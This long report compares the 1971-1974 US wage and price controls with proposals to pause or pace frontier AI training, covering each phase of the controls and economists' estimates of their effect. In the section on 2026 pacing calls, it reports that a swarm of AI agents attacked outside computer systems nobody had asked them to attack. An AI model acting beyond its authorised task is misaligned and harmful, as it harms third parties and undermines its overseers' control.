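# The US wage and price controls of 1971 to 1974 as a guide to a temporary pause on large AI training runs

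## The question and the two policies compared

Between August 1971 and April 1974 the US government set legal limits on wages and prices, the first time it had done so in peacetime. The programme began with a 90-day freeze, which went well. An account in VQR, the Virginia Quarterly Review, describes remarkable public support and a design so simple that public pressure did most of the enforcing. The programme as a whole has a much worse reputation. The economic historian Robert Higgs, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024), wrote in 1988 that it "had worked so poorly". Murphy (2022), in *Ninety-day freeze on wages and prices*, judges that the measures failed to control inflation, which peaked at over 12 percent by 1974.

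Since 2023, researchers, company staff and some politicians have called for a temporary pause on the largest AI training runs, or for some other limit on the computing power that goes into AI. They disagree with their critics, and often with each other, about how such a limit would fare. The US wage and price controls of 1971 to 1974 are a well-documented case of a government imposing temporary limits and then lifting them. They are an awkward precedent, because a short limit worked but the longer programme around it did not. The question is how much of that record applies to a limit on AI training.

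### The controls

Wage and price controls are legal limits on what employers may pay and what sellers may charge. A freeze, the bluntest kind, holds wages or prices at their current level for a set time. President Richard Nixon had resisted both. According to a PBS history, he told his advisers in late June 1971 that there would be no wage-price board, then gave way at a Camp David meeting on August 13 to 15. Financial History (2021) reports that he stressed there that the freeze was temporary and refused to consider a long-term programme. But controls continued after the 90-day freeze ended. The government brought in rules on permitted increases, loosened them in January 1973, froze prices again that June and let the programme expire on April 30, 1974.

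Inflation of 12 percent is weaker evidence that the controls failed than it seems, because other things also affected prices. The administration stimulated demand while the controls held prices down, and shortages of oil and raw materials followed. Judging the controls therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. In *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and the Price Level*, the economists Alan Blinder and William Newton estimated that by February 1974 the controls had lowered prices, excluding food and energy, by 3 to 4 percent. A burst of catch-up inflation then left prices only zero to 2 percent below what they would have been without controls. So the controls probably did lower prices, but much or all of the effect was temporary.

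### Frontier training runs

A training run is the process in which an AI model learns from data or from practice on tasks. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. When training on text, the model predicts the next word fragment, and a program measures the error and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. This process covers trillions of fragments.

All of this takes compute, the computing power used for AI. A run's size is usually measured in total FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text, so training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion fragments takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips companies used for training in 2024 can each do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At the practical rate, the run would take one chip about 8,000 years,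 or 100,000 chips about a month if fast links join them, since the chips must keep pooling their results.

A company that wants to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time, needs a vast number of scarce chips, enough power to run them, and engineers who can keep the training run going for weeks. Few companies can pay for that. A limit looks enforceable mainly because inspectors would have only a handful of firms to watch, whereas the 1971 freeze covered a whole economy.

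Inference means running a model. It happens after training, when customers or the company's own staff use the model, and also during training, because a model that learns by practising on tasks has to run to practise. Inference can also use the same chips as training. Any rule that treats training and inference differently has to account for both the overlap and the shared chips.

### Four policies that get called a pause

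A pause is a temporary stop to some defined part of AI development, and most of the confusion in the debate is about which part. People are discussing at least four different policies.

The simplest kind of pause is a training pause, under which nobody may start a run above a certain size for a set time. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate on the subject, gives the example of a ban on models that take more training compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Smaller models would stay legal or need a regulator's review. The debate's participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant. During a training pause, companies can still buy chips, serve customers and look for better methods, so they can build up unused capacity for a bigger run. Critics call this a compute overhang.

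A research cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable, and leaves the rest for customers and safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 percent on serving customers. Under the cap, capabilities research would get 19 percent and customers 51 percent. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Because the cap limits the share rather than the amount, a company that stayed at 19 percent while doubling its stock of chips would double its research compute without breaking the rule.

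Another option is a hardware freeze, which bans new chips or new data centres for a set time. A general freeze on compute spending also falls into this category. New York adopted a version in July 2026, when it barred new large data centres for up to a year while it writes rules to protect its environment and power grid, according to Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) puts the threshold at 50 megawatts and calls the moratorium the first to cover a whole state. A hardware freeze does not restrict chips already in place, and it limits inference as well as training. New York's moratorium was not meant to slow AI research, and a company can still build in another state.

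The newest of the four is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted one in November 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research on improving future ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes 60 to 90 days for a version that would bind every frontier company by law (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). A waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and does not cap the size of a run or the number of chips.

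*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts such schemes differently, into input limits, speed limits and safety gates. The training pause, the research cap and the hardware freeze are input limits, and the waiting period is a speed limit. Safety gates hold a model back until it meets a standard. They have no end date, so a 90-day freeze is a poor guide to them.

None of the four AI proposals is a price control, which is the largest difference between the two cases. In 1971 the government set price ceilings, and a ceiling below the market price leaves buyers wanting more than sellers offer. The AI proposals limit quantities or timing. A quantity limit makes each permitted unit more valuable, so the pressure to evade it takes a different form. Both policies place a legal limit on something driven by strong forces, and both set a date on which the limit ends.

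### Calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

The best-known request for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

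In 2026 AI companies and their employees revived the subject. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released on July 28, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", on the grounds that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The list of signatories has grown to 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asks for the option to pause or slow down, but it does not ask anyone to do so now, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

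"Pacing" has come to mean deliberately slowing AI progress without necessarily stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is the fullest case for pacing from the head of a frontier company. It gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which he takes as a warning of what a more capable swarm with similar faults could do. He thinks the 2023 idea of slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could say how to use the extra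 time when models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. But he thinks today's models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies with government support, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

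Amodei does not want a pause. In the September essay he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The essay then outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. A pause would bind the company Amodei runs, so he has an interest in opposing one, though the same interest would give him reason to oppose the speed limits he asks for.

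That a pause is infeasible and that it is undesirable are separate objections, and the history of price controls helps only with the first. It offers evidence about whether a government can make a temporary limit hold, but not about whether China would overtake the United States during a pause or how many patients would wait longer for a cure.

Amodei has critics on both sides. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants a full stop. He compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Leicht is open to pacing but thinks a pause would be a blunder, because AI progress would halt and then resume from a worse position. Critics of price controls make a similar argument about what happens when controls end, but Leicht's claim about AI has not yet been tested.

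No national government is known to have imposed a general freeze on AI training or on compute spending, so any claim that such a freeze "fails" is a prediction. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a US Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, is the first to address pacing directly. It would let a federal AI office limit how fast a company's models may gain capabilities, or limit the inputs that go into them. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Bernie Sanders has asked Congress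 for more, including a pause on advanced AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### Three claims to test

Nobody appears to have published an argument about an AI pause based on the Nixon controls. The comparison is this report's own, and it may turn out to be a poor one. It is easier to check as three claims, because each could be true of prices but not of compute, or the other way round.

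One claim is that a temporary limit works at first, and the 90-day freeze is the obvious evidence for it. A limit on AI training would work if companies carried out fewer or smaller training runs while it was in force than they otherwise would have. The claim would fail if companies could easily move the same work into runs just under the threshold, or if the limit had no effect because shortages of chips or electricity were already limiting their training runs.

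Critics of temporary limits put more weight on the claim that the effect disappears when the limit ends. Blinder and Newton's estimate is the best-known evidence for this claim about price controls. In AI, the equivalent would be unusually fast progress after a pause, until models were about as capable as they would have been without it. How much this matters depends on the limit's purpose. A price freeze achieves little for consumers beyond a temporary saving if prices then return to their old path, but a training pause followed by such a catch-up would still have delayed the most capable models by some months, and people like Amodei want that time. The 1971 freeze was also partly meant to give the government time, to design the controls that came next, so its record is evidence of how governments use such time.

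The remaining claim is that firms evade limits even when there are only a few to watch. The wage and price controls covered millions of sellers, while a pause would cover a handful of AI companies. The small number makes inspection easier, but each company also has a great deal to gain from a loophole and the staff to find one. Leicht thinks that limits on inputs such as compute look fairly easy to game.

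## The administrative record of the controls, 1971 to 1974

The legal basis for the controls was the Economic Stabilization Act, which a Democratic Congress passed in August 1970. It let the president impose mandatory limits on wages, prices and rents. Kosters and Ahalt (1977), in *Controls and Inflation*, point out that the act could embarrass Nixon whether or not he used it. According to *Financial History*, Treasury Secretary John Connally told Congress early in 1971 that Nixon still had no interest in controls but would accept a renewal of the power.

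Nixon first used the Economic Stabilization Act on a single industry, construction. Construction unions had won average first-year increases of 19.6 percent in pay and benefits in 1970, and in March 1971 he set up a committee of union, employer and public members to review new contracts. The committee reviewed more than 1,500 contracts and rejected over a fifth in their original form. First-year increases fell to about 11 percent, according to the official account, *Inflation Control Under the Economic Stabilization Act*, in the Economic Report of the President (1972).

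The general controls followed in August and went through five stages. The inflation figures in the table come from Kosters and Ahalt. For comparison, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the eight months before the controls.

| Stage | Main rule | Main exemptions | Enforcement | Consumer price inflation (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First freeze (Phase I), Aug 15 to Nov 13, 1971 | No price, wage or rent above its level in the previous 30 days | Raw farm products, exports, some import costs | Office of Emergency Preparedness (300 staff) and 2,500 tax officials, some part-time | 2.0% |
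| Phase II, Nov 14, 1971 to Jan 11, 1973 | Pay rises up to 5.5%; price rises in proportion to costs; limit on profit margins | Raw farm products, exports, imports at first sale, low-paid workers, small firms from May 1972 | About 3,700 staff, most of them tax officials | 3.7% |
| Phase III, Jan 11 to June 13, 1973 | Looser Phase II rules, which most firms applied themselves | As in Phase II, plus rents | Cost of Living Council | 8.3% |
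| Second freeze, June 13 to Aug 12, 1973 | No price rises | Raw farm products; wages, which stayed under existing rules | Cost of Living Council | 3.8% |
| Phase IV, Aug 12, 1973 to Apr 30, 1974 | Price rises to match higher costs dollar for dollar | As in Phase III, plus utilities, lumber and a growing list of industries | Cost of Living Council | 11.5% |

### The first freeze

Officials did almost no planning for the freeze, because a leak might have set off a rush of price rises. The freeze surprised most of the people who had to run it. The Cost of Living Council, a group of cabinet-level officials, made the policy, and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, which normally handled natural disasters, carried it out with staff borrowed from other agencies. Financial History (2021) counts 360 offices of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and 2,019 rural farm-programme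 offices.

During the freeze, a seller could charge no more than the highest price at which it had made at least a tenth of its sales in the 30 days before the freeze. Wages stayed at the rate workers had received in that period, even if a signed contract promised them a rise during the freeze. The council reasoned that honouring these contracts would favour the workers who had them and squeeze employers whose own prices were frozen. Sellers could not raise prices to cover higher costs. Raw farm products were exempt, so some food processors had to pay more for ingredients while their selling prices stayed frozen.

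The council considered nearly 6,000 requests for exemptions and exceptions and granted five individual exemptions. About a million inquiries came in, mostly by telephone, and nearly 50,000 of them were complaints. Officials found no violation in over 60 percent of the complaints. The IRS also made more than 85,000 spot checks and found over 90 percent compliance. About 200 violators refused to comply after a first contact, and eight cases had reached court by the time the freeze ended.

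Those numbers come from the administration that ran the freeze, but price data support them. The Labor Department compared 120,000 consumer prices in October and November 1971, excluding raw farm products, and found that 86 percent had not changed. About 7 percent had risen, some legally. The overall index still rose slightly, partly because the freeze did not cover about a tenth of it and partly because some pre-freeze price changes entered the data late. In *Phase II*, the Brookings economist Bosworth (1972) had many criticisms of what came next, but he also thought the freeze had been quite successful at stopping wage and price increases.

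This is fairly direct evidence that a short, blunt limit can hold, but two of the conditions that helped would be hard to reproduce for AI. First, nobody had time to raise prices before the freeze, whereas a training pause that went through Congress would give companies months to start runs or order chips, unless an official used emergency powers. Second, everyone knew the freeze would end in 90 days, which is why the council could treat hardship as bearable. The official account called an indefinite freeze "unworkable in a dynamic economy", since prices have to move as products and demand change.

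### The rules of Phase II

The administration replaced the freeze with more flexible rules because it feared that the pressure built up during the freeze would wreck a rigid system. It expected a temporary burst of increases and accepted it. Consumer prices did rise faster at first, at an annual rate of 4.8 percent from November 1971 to February 1972, and then slowed to 3.0 percent for the rest of 1972, according to the Economic Report of the President (1973).

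The Cost of Living Council now set the overall goal of 2 to 3 percent inflation by the end of 1972 and decided who was covered. Two new bodies wrote the detailed rules. The Pay Board had 15 members, five each from labour, business and the public. The Price Commission had seven public members and aimed to hold average price increases to 2.5 percent a year.

The Pay Board's standard for new contracts was a rise of 5.5 percent a year. If output per hour grows by 3 percent, a 5.5 percent pay rise adds about 2.5 percent to the labour cost of each unit, and prices that follow labour costs rise by about the same amount. The board allowed exceptions of up to 7 percent, for instance for workers whose earlier raises had fallen behind or whose pay traditionally followed another group's. Congress then excluded several kinds of fringe benefit from the standard, which in effect raised it to 6.2 percent.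 It also exempted the "working poor". The council set the limit for that group at $1.90 an hour, but the limit rose to $2.75 after a court ruled that Congress had intended a more generous one. By the end of 1972 the exemption covered about 40 percent of private workers outside farming.

The price rule let manufacturers and service companies raise prices by the same percentage as their costs had risen. Shops and wholesalers could keep their usual percentage markup over what they paid for goods, but could not add anything for higher wages or rent. If a firm raised prices, its overall profit as a share of sales also could not exceed the average for the best two of its three fiscal years before August 1971.

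Suppose a manufacturer sells one product for $100. Each unit costs $90 to make ($40 for labour, $40 for materials and $10 for overhead), so the profit is $10, or 10 percent of the price. The company gives its workers a 5.5 percent raise, and its materials become 2 percent more expensive. The commission assumes that output per hour in the industry grows by 3 percent a year, so it allows a labour cost increase of only about 2.5 percent, or $1. Materials add 80 cents. The total allowed increase is $1.80, or 2 percent of $90, so the company may raise its price by 2 percent, to $102. Its profit rises to $10.20 and remains 10 percent of the price.

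The profit limit could reduce that increase. If the company's margin in its best two years had averaged 9 percent, it could charge at most about $100.88. After a large settlement for coal miners, the commission also stopped accepting pay increases above 5.5 percent as grounds for a higher price, even if the Pay Board had approved them.

In the example, the company earns 20 cents more per unit because its costs went up. Bosworth thought this was a serious flaw, since it gave firms a reason to let costs rise.

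### Phase II at work

Oversight depended on a firm's size. Tier I was about 1,500 firms with annual sales of $100 million or more, which together accounted for 45 percent of all sales. They had to notify the Price Commission and wait for approval before raising a price. Tier II was about 1,000 firms with sales between $50 million and $100 million, which could raise prices without prior approval but had to report quarterly. Tier III was some 10 million smaller businesses, which filed no reports but had to follow the same rules and could be inspected. Pay controls had similar tiers, and raises for groups of 5,000 or more workers needed prior approval. In May 1972 the Cost of Living Council exempted most firms with 60 or fewer employees, which by Bosworth's count removed about 5 million firms and 19 million workers from the programme.

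The Price Commission had about 500 staff and the Pay Board had 75. About 3,000 people in the IRS handled questions, complaints and inspections, and 170 at the Justice Department provided legal support. The Pay Board was smaller partly because employers usually want to pay less and so had their own reasons to enforce a limit on wages, while no private party with access to a company's accounts had the same interest in enforcing a limit on its prices.

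During the freeze, shoppers could help enforce the rules by comparing a price with last month's. Phase II made that much harder. Shops had to post their base prices, but each shop's legal ceiling moved with its wholesale costs, so two shops on the same street could have different ceilings for the same tin of soup. The Economic Report of the President for 1972 conceded that the public could hardly tell whether a price above the posted one was legal.

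The commission depended on the companies' own figures. At first it let each firm estimate its own productivity growth, but firms asking for a price rise gave abnormally low estimates, so it switched to industry-wide figures. Firms could still forecast their own sales, and a low forecast made a larger increase look justified because it spread overhead over fewer units. Bosworth concluded that the commission would never understand a company as well as its managers did, and that the cost rule was so flexible that most requests met it. An auditor deciding how much of an AI company's compute goes to capabilities research would face a similar problem. A ban on training runs above a stated size is more like the freeze and looks easier to check.

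To save work on both sides, the commission also made "term limit" agreements. A firm promised to keep its average price increase to about 2 percent over a year, later 1.8 percent, and could then change individual prices without asking for approval, up to a maximum for each product. About 190 firms, with combined sales of at least $150 billion, had signed by August 1972. The agreements suited companies with fast-growing productivity, and Bosworth thought some of their industries should have had price increases close to zero.

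By the middle of that month the commission had decided 4,741 requests and granted 93 percent of them. The average increase was 3.2 percent on the products concerned and 1.7 percent across all sales of the firms that applied. The Pay Board was sometimes tougher. In January 1972 it rejected contracts that would have given more than 100,000 aerospace workers raises of about 12 percent in the first year. But Bosworth estimates that the board's cuts to individual contracts took at most a couple of tenths of a percentage point off average wage growth. In his view most of the board's effect on wages came from its published 5.5 percent standard, because employers could point to it when they bargained.

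Controls can be effective even when most requests are approved, since firms may not ask for increases they know will be refused. But a high approval rate makes compliance harder to judge. In the first quarter of 1972, 16 percent of about 700 reporting Tier I firms had profit margins above their limit, though not all were breaking the rule, which applied to the full year. By mid-August officials had issued 40 violation orders to Tier I and Tier II firms. Bosworth also noticed that industrial wholesale prices had risen by one and a half to two times as much as the approvals for Tier I firms implied. Other firms may have been raising prices faster, the index may have been picking up list prices that nobody paid, or a substantial number of firms may have been breaking the rules.

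Measured inflation came down. Over all of Phase II, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 3.7 percent, or 2.8 percent without food. The share of workers covered by new large union contracts who got first-year raises above 10 percent fell from 61 percent in 1971 to 13 percent in 1972. The 1973 Economic Report of the President called the system successful by any historical standard.

The administrative record cannot show how much of this the controls caused. Kosters and Ahalt give good reasons to expect smaller wage increases in 1972 even without controls. Unions that had signed long contracts in the late 1960s fell behind inflation and won very large raises when those contracts expired in 1970 and 1971. By 1972 most had caught up. Productivity was also growing fast as the economy recovered, which held down costs. Many ceilings were too high to matter. In December 1972, wholesale industrial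 prices could have risen by about 1.5 percent before every product reached its original ceiling. Bosworth accepts that the statistics do not prove the controls worked, but he finds the timing hard to dismiss, since two and a half years of rising unemployment had barely slowed inflation before August 1971.

The evidence that the controls had an effect is strongest in construction. First-year raises in new construction contracts fell from 17.6 percent in 1970 to 5.0 percent in 1973, and the decline began the same year as the controls on the industry. Kosters and Ahalt are cautious about the rest of the economy but think the controls made a significant difference in construction.

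### Phase III

Nixon announced the next stage of the controls on January 11, 1973, in his *Special Message to the Congress Announcing Phase III* (The American Presidency Project). He set a goal of 2.5 percent inflation or less by the end of the year and said the country could prepare for the end of controls by relying more on voluntary cooperation. He abolished the Pay Board and the Price Commission and gave their work to the Cost of Living Council, under a new director, John Dunlop.

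Most firms no longer needed permission to raise prices. They decided for themselves what the standards allowed, and the largest reported afterwards. Mandatory controls continued in food processing and retailing, health care and construction. The profit limit became easier to meet because firms could now count more recent years, and it no longer applied to firms whose prices rose by an average of 1.5 percent or less. The government could still intervene if a company raised prices too much.

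The break in the formal rules was smaller than it looked. The old cost rules remained the standard, and even the latest decisions of the two abolished bodies stayed binding, as Time's *Phase III That Championship Season* reported. Many economists raised their inflation forecasts for 1973 only slightly, from about 3.5 percent to perhaps 3.75.

Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 8.3 percent during the five months of Phase III, and food prices at 20.8 percent. The government put ceilings on meat prices at the end of March. In May it again required the largest firms to give notice of price increases once their average increase passed 1.5 percent. By then price increases had spread well beyond food, and most people thought Phase III had failed.

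Kosters and Ahalt make a convincing case that loosening the rules too early was not the main cause of the jump from 3.7 to 8.3 percent. The acceleration began in December 1972, before the rules changed, and in food, where controls stayed mandatory. Most of the largest increases elsewhere would have been legal under Phase II, because costs had risen too. If companies had been exploiting the looser rules, their profit margins would probably have widened unusually fast, but margins barely grew in the first quarter of 1973 and then shrank. Poor harvests abroad, a weaker dollar and a boom in most of the large industrial economies explain more of the jump.

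The controls may still have contributed indirectly. By delaying price increases in 1972, they may have hidden how much inflationary pressure had built up, so the government kept stimulating demand for too long. Kosters and Ahalt raise this only as a possibility.

### The second freeze and Phase IV

Public and congressional pressure for tougher action led to another freeze on June 13, 1973, which covered prices but not wages and could last up to 60 days. The administration's economists expected the disruption to outweigh any benefit. The disruption was worst in food, because raw farm products were still exempt and their prices kept rising while processors and shops could not raise their own. Food came out of the freeze on July 18, more than three weeks before Phase IV took full effect. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 3.8 percent during the freeze, much more slowly than before or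 after, but two months is a very short period for calculating an annual rate.

Phase IV began on August 12 and brought back most of Phase II in a stricter form. Firms could pass on higher costs only dollar for dollar. The manufacturer in the earlier example could now raise its price by $1.80 instead of $2, and its profit would stay at $10. Firms with sales above $100 million again had to give 30 days' notice of price increases, and could then go ahead unless the council objected. Time reported in the autumn that hundreds of these firms were filing notices, for products from beer to brake linings.

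The stricter rules coincided with much stronger pressure on prices. World prices for farm products and oil were rising, and the council could not hold American prices far below them without losing supplies to foreign buyers. More ceilings were below the market price than in earlier phases, a problem mostly confined to lumber during Phase II. Officials usually tolerated the resulting disruption unless someone could show serious harm.

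Petrol stations were particularly hard to police. The IRS found about 20 percent of the stations it checked charging above the legal ceiling, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Giberson's *Gas Price Gouging on Rise*, and it was training 1,000 more investigators to bring the total to about 2,500. The violation rate in the 1971 spot checks had been under 10 percent. The comparison is rough, because inspectors may have chosen stations differently, but the higher rate is consistent with a ceiling that was now well below what buyers would pay.

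At the same time, the council was dismantling the system by releasing industries one by one, slowly at first and faster in early 1974. It never published detailed criteria for release. Industry representatives often had to make promises in return, such as price restraint, new investment or better labour relations. Lumber got out early because its prices were falling. Fertiliser prices were rising sharply, but the council freed them too, since higher prices at home would increase domestic supply. Kosters and Ahalt credit this approach with avoiding a disorderly collapse under lawsuits or pressure from Congress. A government could end a limit on AI training in the same way, releasing companies in return for commitments on testing or security. But the order of release would matter more with only a handful of companies, because the first one released would gain a lead over direct rivals.

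By April 30, 1974, when the legal authority for the controls expired, they covered only 12 percent of the consumer price index, down from 44 percent when decontrol began. Congress did not act on the administration's request to keep some limited powers. The Cost of Living Council closed on July 1, according to CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*. Controls on petroleum continued under a separate law. President Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon in August, sent Congress the programme's last quarterly report that October. Ford (1974), in *Message to the Congress*, wrote that the programme's greatest lasting value may have been "convincing proof" that controls could not solve the economy's long-range problems.

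Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 12.2 percent in the eight months after the controls ended on April 30, 1974, only slightly faster than during Phase IV. But that date is a poor dividing line, because many prices were already free by then. Some of the catch-up that Blinder and Newton estimate in *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and the Price Level* came while the programme was still officially in force.

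## Statistical estimates of the effect on prices and wages

Economists have mostly used equations to estimate how prices would have moved from 1971 to 1974 without the controls. Their estimates of the controls' effect differ more in size than in direction.

### Building the counterfactual

An inflation equation relates the growth of prices to its usual causes, such as wages, productivity, demand and past inflation. Economists choose the weight on each cause so that the equation matches many years of recorded inflation as closely as possible. They can then enter the wages and unemployment of 1972 to estimate what inflation would have been without controls. If the equation gives 5 percent and prices actually rose 3 percent, the estimated effect of the controls is a reduction of 2 percentage points.

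One way to estimate the effect of the controls is to fit a wage or price equation only to the years before August 1971 and count every later forecasting error as an effect of the controls. But if the dollar falls and the equation contains no exchange rate, the resulting inflation is wrongly attributed to the controls. Another way is to fit the equation to the whole period and add a variable that switches on during the controls, often with a second one for the months after they end. This allows for ordinary errors, but the on-off variable still picks up anything else unusual about those months. It also treats a freeze on nearly everything the same as a late stage in which half of all prices were free of controls.

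In *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and the Price Level*, Blinder and Newton deal with that last problem by using official records to estimate the share of the consumer price index under control each month. The share was 91 percent during the first freeze and 55 percent by December 1972. It fell to 48 percent in January 1973, returned to 91 percent during the second freeze and then stayed at 43 percent until early 1974. Some of these numbers are guesses. For example, the Cost of Living Council never estimated how much of the index the small-firm exemption of May 1972 had freed, so Blinder and Newton assumed 8 percent. The series also doesn't measure how strict the controls were. Coverage was lower in Phase IV than in Phase III, although the rules were tougher.

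### The first two years

In *The Response of Wages and Prices to the First Two Years*, written while the controls were still in force, Robert Gordon (1973) fitted wage and price equations to data from 1954 to 1970 and used them to forecast wages and prices through the third quarter of 1973. During the first freeze and Phase II, prices outside farming rose about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the equations predicted. A similar exercise with a large model used at the Federal Reserve put the difference at 2.1 points.

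Gordon found that the price increases of 1973 had not cancelled this gain, although many people thought they had. Prices outside farming were still rising about 0.6 percent a year more slowly than he estimated they would have without controls, because strong demand and slower productivity growth would have raised inflation in 1973 anyway.

His results for wages were quite different. Wages rose 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than predicted during the first freeze and Phase II, and 1.1 points more slowly in 1973, but only because slower price increases had reduced the pressure for higher pay. After accounting for actual price increases, he found that the controls had no direct effect on wages. This is hard to reconcile with Bosworth's view that the 5.5 percent pay standard helped employers in negotiations. It fits better with Kosters and Ahalt's argument that most unions had caught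 up by 1972 and would have settled for less anyway. An average for the whole economy could also hide an effect in one industry, such as construction.

If prices slowed and wages did not, profit margins had to shrink. By the third quarter of 1973, the ratio of prices to labour costs was 2.5 percent below Gordon's no-controls path. He expected firms to restore their margins once the controls ended, making inflation unusually fast for a while, and wrote that the policy's short-run success "guarantees its long-run failure". This prediction deserves more weight than an explanation fitted afterwards, because Gordon published it before most of the catch-up happened. In the discussion of Gordon's paper, the economist William Nordhaus was less sure that the controls had caused the squeeze, since profits had already been under pressure for several years before August 1971.

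Gordon's mechanism is also the part of his work most relevant to AI. The controls held down prices but not most of the costs behind them. Similarly, a training pause could hold back large runs while a compute overhang builds up.

### An equation with a catch-up term

Gordon's data ended too early to measure the catch-up. Blinder and Newton had monthly data from January 1961 to December 1977, or 204 months, of which 32 fell under the controls. They left out food and energy prices, which they did not try to explain. One version of their equation, with the numbers rounded, is:

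π = −0.0065 − 0.0022λ − 0.11Δ + 0.82w − 0.0026 log U + 0.088(1 − λ)S

Here π is monthly inflation, and λ is the share of prices under control. Δ is productivity growth above its trend, w is wage growth after allowing for that trend, and U is the unemployment rate. The wage and unemployment terms are sums over many past months. S is a weighted sum of the shares of the index that the government freed from control in recent months.

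The second term gives the effect of the controls while they last. If the government controlled every price, monthly inflation would be about 0.22 percentage points lower, or some 2.6 points a year. The last term gives the catch-up after industries leave the controls. Blinder and Newton assumed that every industry leaves with prices 8.8 percent below their normal level and closes that gap over the next eight months or so. If an industry that makes up a tenth of the index is the last to leave, its catch-up adds about 0.9 percent to the whole index. They called the assumption that all industries behave alike "heroic", and they also assumed that the second freeze created no new gap.

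Another version measures demand by personal income instead of unemployment. In it, the controls have a slightly larger effect while they last, and the gap at decontrol is only 6.2 percent.

To find the total effect, they added an equation for wages, since lower prices lead to smaller pay rises, which lower prices further. Like Gordon, they found no direct effect of the controls on wages. They then ran each version forward from August 1971 with and without the controls and compared the price levels.

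Using unemployment to measure demand, Blinder and Newton estimated that prices were 2.0 percent below the no-controls level at the end of 1972 and 3.1 percent below it in February 1974. By October 1974 the difference was 0.03 percent. Using personal income instead, they estimated that prices were 4.2 percent below the no-controls level in February 1974, were still 2.2 percent below it in October, and never fully returned to it. The two versions fit the data about equally well, but Blinder and Newton slightly preferred the unemployment version, partly because its estimate of how wages affect prices is more plausible.

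Evidence from individual industries supports the idea of a catch-up. Blinder (1982), in *The Anatomy of Double-Digit Inflation in the 1970s*, examined prices after the council freed them. Car makers left the controls in December 1973 after promising not to raise prices quickly. New car prices barely moved in the nine months before February 1974, then rose at an annual rate of 14 percent until November. Sales were weak and unsold cars were piling up, so strong demand is an unlikely explanation. The paper industry left the controls in March 1974 after promising restraint until summer. Between August and December, the price of toilet tissue rose at an annual rate of 77 percent. The paper example is weaker evidence of a catch-up, because a worldwide shortage of raw materials was also pushing prices up.

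### Why a return to the old path looks like a burst of inflation

After controls end, prices have to rise faster than normal just to return to the path they would have followed without controls. Suppose prices would rise 5 percent a year without controls, and controls hold the increase to 3 percent for two years. To return to the old path one year after controls end, prices would have to rise about 9 percent in that year.

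| | Index without controls | Index with controls | Inflation with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.0 | 100.0 | |
| Year 1 | 105.0 | 103.0 | 3.0% |
| Year 2 | 110.3 | 106.1 | 3.0% |
| Year 3 | 115.8 | 115.8 | 9.1% |
| Year 4 | 121.6 | 121.6 | 5.0% |

Inflation triples in the third year, but prices never exceed the level they would have reached without controls. If prices caught up in eight months instead of a year, inflation over those months would run at an annual rate of about 11 percent. Actual inflation followed a similar pattern. Consumer prices excluding food and energy rose at an annual rate of 5.9 percent from June 1973 to February 1974, 12.7 percent from February to October, and 7.8 percent over the next eight months.

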